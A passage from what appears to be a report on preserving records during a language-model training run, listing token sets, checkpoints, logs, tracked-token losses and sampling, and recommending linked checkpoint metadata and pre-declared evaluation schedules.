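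2. **A frozen token set.** The file takes 40 MB. The project has to choose the texts before training, because it can't remove them from the training data afterwards.
3. **Weights at 154 checkpoints, with full training states at about 10 of them.** Replaying part of the run can replace a lost checkpoint, but 1,000 steps cost $80,000.
4. **Training logs.** They are small but easy to lose. For much of the Agaram run, the software copied checkpoints off the rented machine but not the metrics and logs, so a failure of that machine would have destroyed the only copy.
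5. **Losses on the tracked tokens.** Anyone with the weights can compute them later for $17 per checkpoint. Only measurements during the run can trigger an alarm, however.
6. **Sampling.** Whole-model and layer measurements need only the saved weights and some training text, so they can wait until the project has money, GPUs or a better sampler.

The records also have to stay connected to each other. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster reinforcement learning, describes a useful format that records each checkpoint's training seed, update number, model hash, time and amount of data processed. It also evaluates checkpoints on a schedule declared in advance, which prevents selecting only those with favourable scores. Both practices add almost nothing to a monitoring budget if the project adopts them before the first training step.
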